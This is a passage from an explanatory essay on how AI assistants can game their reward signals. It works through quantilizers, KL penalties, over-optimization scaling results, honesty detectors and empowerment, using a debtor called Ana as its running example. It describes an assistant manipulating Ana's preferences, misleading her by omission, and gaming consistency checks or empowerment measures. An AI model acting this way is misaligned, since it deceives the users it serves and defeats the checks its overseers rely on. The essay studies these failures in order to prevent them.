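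This detector does have an advantage over an estimate of Ana's welfare, because changing Ana's mind doesn't help the AI pass. Kazeev and Phan define honesty by comparing what an AI says with what its own probabilities indicate. They suggest asking the same question in prompts with different framings and checking whether the AI's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. If the assistant tells Ana there is a 90% chance that her creditors will give up, but tells a debt lawyer 15%, the check would flag the inconsistency.

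An assistant could pass such a check by saying 90% to everyone. Kazeev and Phan's separate accuracy constraint, measured by forecasting scores, could catch this, because creditors either give up or they don't. It would be harder to catch an assistant that truthfully tells Ana that some creditors give up and leaves her to draw the wrong conclusion. Kazeev and Phan's definition rules out statements that are misleading or strategically incomplete, but they also let the AI choose its framing, its emphasis and when to reveal information, as an honest doctor would. A detector would therefore have to distinguish a fact that the assistant is tactfully holding back until later from one it never intends to mention.

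A perfect detector would stop the assistant from misleading Ana about the facts, which would close much of the second route. It would leave the first route open, as Kanwal and Tran's limit on factual errors does, because the assistant could still persuade Ana that money isn't worth worrying about.

The constraint also rules out some lies that would have helped, and a refusal leaves Ana with her debts. Kazeev and Phan accept a standard of honesty stricter than society's but not absolute, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch. The AI may therefore write a persuasive pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. How strictly a developer enforces honesty then depends partly on what users will tolerate.

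### Optimizing less

Designers could also limit how hard the AI searches for a high score, rather than trying to rule out particular kinds of behavior as the proposals so far do. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed one way to limit the search, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base policy the designers trust, such as the replies careful human advisers would give. It ranks those replies by estimated reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with each reply weighted by how often the base policy would give it.

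No reply can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. The expected amount of any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, therefore can't rise by more than that factor.

Suppose an estimator correctly rates doing nothing 4, soothing 3 and solving 8, but rates persuasion 9 instead of 2. Suppose also that the base policy does nothing 40% of the time, soothes 39%, solves 20% and persuades 1%.

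| Fraction q | How often it persuades | Average estimated rating | Average rating by informed Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 1% | 4.46 | 4.39 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 5.70 | 5.56 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 8.05 | 7.70 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 8.10 | 7.40 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 9.00 | 2.00 |

A moderate q gets nearly all the benefit of solving Ana's problem. But the estimated rating keeps rising as q shrinks, so the designers can't use it to decide when to stop lowering q.

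The guarantee also weakens over time. With q = 0.1, the chance of persuasion on both of two particular evenings rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a factor of 100 instead of 10. Over 300 evenings, the assistant would persuade Ana about 30 times, compared with 3 under the base policy. The designers could apply the quantilizer to plans for the whole year, but they would need to know how likely the base policy was to produce each plan. The guarantee would also be nearly useless if the base policy often persuaded people.

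Developers more often subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. They measure the departure by the *KL divergence*,

D = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where π(a) is the new probability of reply a and π₀(a) is the old one. In the example, a policy that always solves has D = log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.6, and one that always persuades has D = log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6. A limit of 2 would allow the first but not the second.

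But D measures how unusual the behavior is, and unusual behavior isn't always worse. Always soothing has D = log(1/0.39) ≈ 0.9, so it incurs a smaller penalty than always solving. If the designers were still using the current-state reward, which already favors soothing, the penalty would increase soothing's advantage over solving.

### How far can training go before it does harm?

Researchers have measured what happens as a model moves away from its reference policy. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. They then optimized against the proxies. When they generated n replies and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed roughly

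d(a − bd), with d = √D,

where a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls, while the proxy score continues to rise.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of training data. In their model, the qualities of possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons between replies, and the policy may move a distance of at most K from the reference policy, the average gain can't exceed

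σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain distance, moving further can't raise this limit, because the data don't contain enough information about which replies are better. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K misses improvements, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

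More comparisons raise the limit on the gain only slowly. If p is 0.01, the limit is about 4.2σ with 300,000 comparisons and about 4.7σ with 3 million. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

These results hold only if the comparisons are correct apart from random noise, and Ana's designers don't have comparisons like that. If an assistant had already persuaded the users who made the comparisons, more data would only make the estimator overestimate the value of persuasion more reliably.

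It also matters which replies the reward misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studied proxies that ranked the best replies in reverse order. Performance could look acceptable while the model stayed close to the reference policy, then collapse as it moved away. The estimator that overrates persuasion also misjudges the highest-scoring replies, so a short trial that keeps the model close to the reference policy might not reveal the error.

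Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, shows similar declines at larger distances, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A distance that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared training with a KL penalty to training that rewarded varied output instead. Without the penalty, models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from the reference without collapsing immediately, while a model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely over-optimized at similar distances.

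Optimizing less limits how far an assistant can exploit any of the three routes, but it closes none of them. It also limits how much the assistant can improve on the base policy. If only one in 1,000 of that policy's replies would get Ana to open her letters, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give such a reply at most one time in 100.

### Keeping Ana's options open

The designers could also reward the assistant for what Ana is able to do, whatever she wants. Researchers call this ability *empowerment* and usually define it as

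E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where s is her present situation, A is her action, S′ is her situation some time later, and p(a) is the probability that she takes each action. I is mutual information, which here measures how much her choice of action reveals about where she will end up. If she can reliably bring about any of eight different futures, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a court judgment leaves her only two, it falls to 1 bit.

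Vivek Myers and colleagues used a related measure in 2024 to train assistants for simulated people without inferring what those people wanted. A 2025 follow-up applied the idea to programming, where the assistant wrote the predictable parts of a program and stopped when the programmer had a real choice to make.

The definition above is appealing in Ana's case because the assistant earns nothing by changing what she wants. Soothing or persuading her leaves her debts in place and doesn't enlarge the set of futures she could reach. But Myers and colleagues' version uses the actions a person actually takes, so an assistant might raise the score by making Ana's choices more varied.

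Having more options doesn't always make someone's life better. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to help her freeze the credit cards she overspends on. She can reach 16 financial situations by next month with the cards (4 bits), but only 4 without them (2 bits). An informed Ana might be sure that freezing the cards is right, but the assistant would lose reward by helping. Looking three years ahead might fix this case, since being out of debt would give her more choices, but it wouldn't fix the case of a recovering gambler who wants a casino to ban her for life.

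An estimator also needs a rule for which futures count as different. If it counts every repayment schedule separately, the assistant could offer Ana 16 schedules that differ only in the day of the month and credit her with 4 bits, even though she would be no better off than with one.

The designers might try to avoid these problems by defining empowerment as Ana's ability to get what *she* wants. Freezing the cards would then count in the assistant's favor. But so would persuading her not to mind the debts, because she could more easily get everything she wanted if she wanted less.

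In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes thinks this problem may have no clean solution. He argues that people judge whether someone was manipulated by whether the choice came from that person's free will or someone else's. The better an AI predicts Ana's response to each thing it might say, the harder it is to separate her choice from the AI's. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell is more optimistic and argues that much of what people value, even fun, derives from empowerment. As Byrnes understands him, an AI could learn what it means to avoid being manipulated itself and apply that to humans. Byrnes replies that an AI with a fixed goal just tries to keep it, whereas people are often still working out what they want.

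One possible fix would be for the assistant to just provide information and have no stake in what Ana ends up wanting. Byrnes rejects this for the AI he has in mind because he doesn't think an AI can explain something unfamiliar well unless it cares whether the listener understands. Ana's assistant may have to try several explanations of compound interest before one makes sense to her, and the one that does may also change how much she minds her debts.
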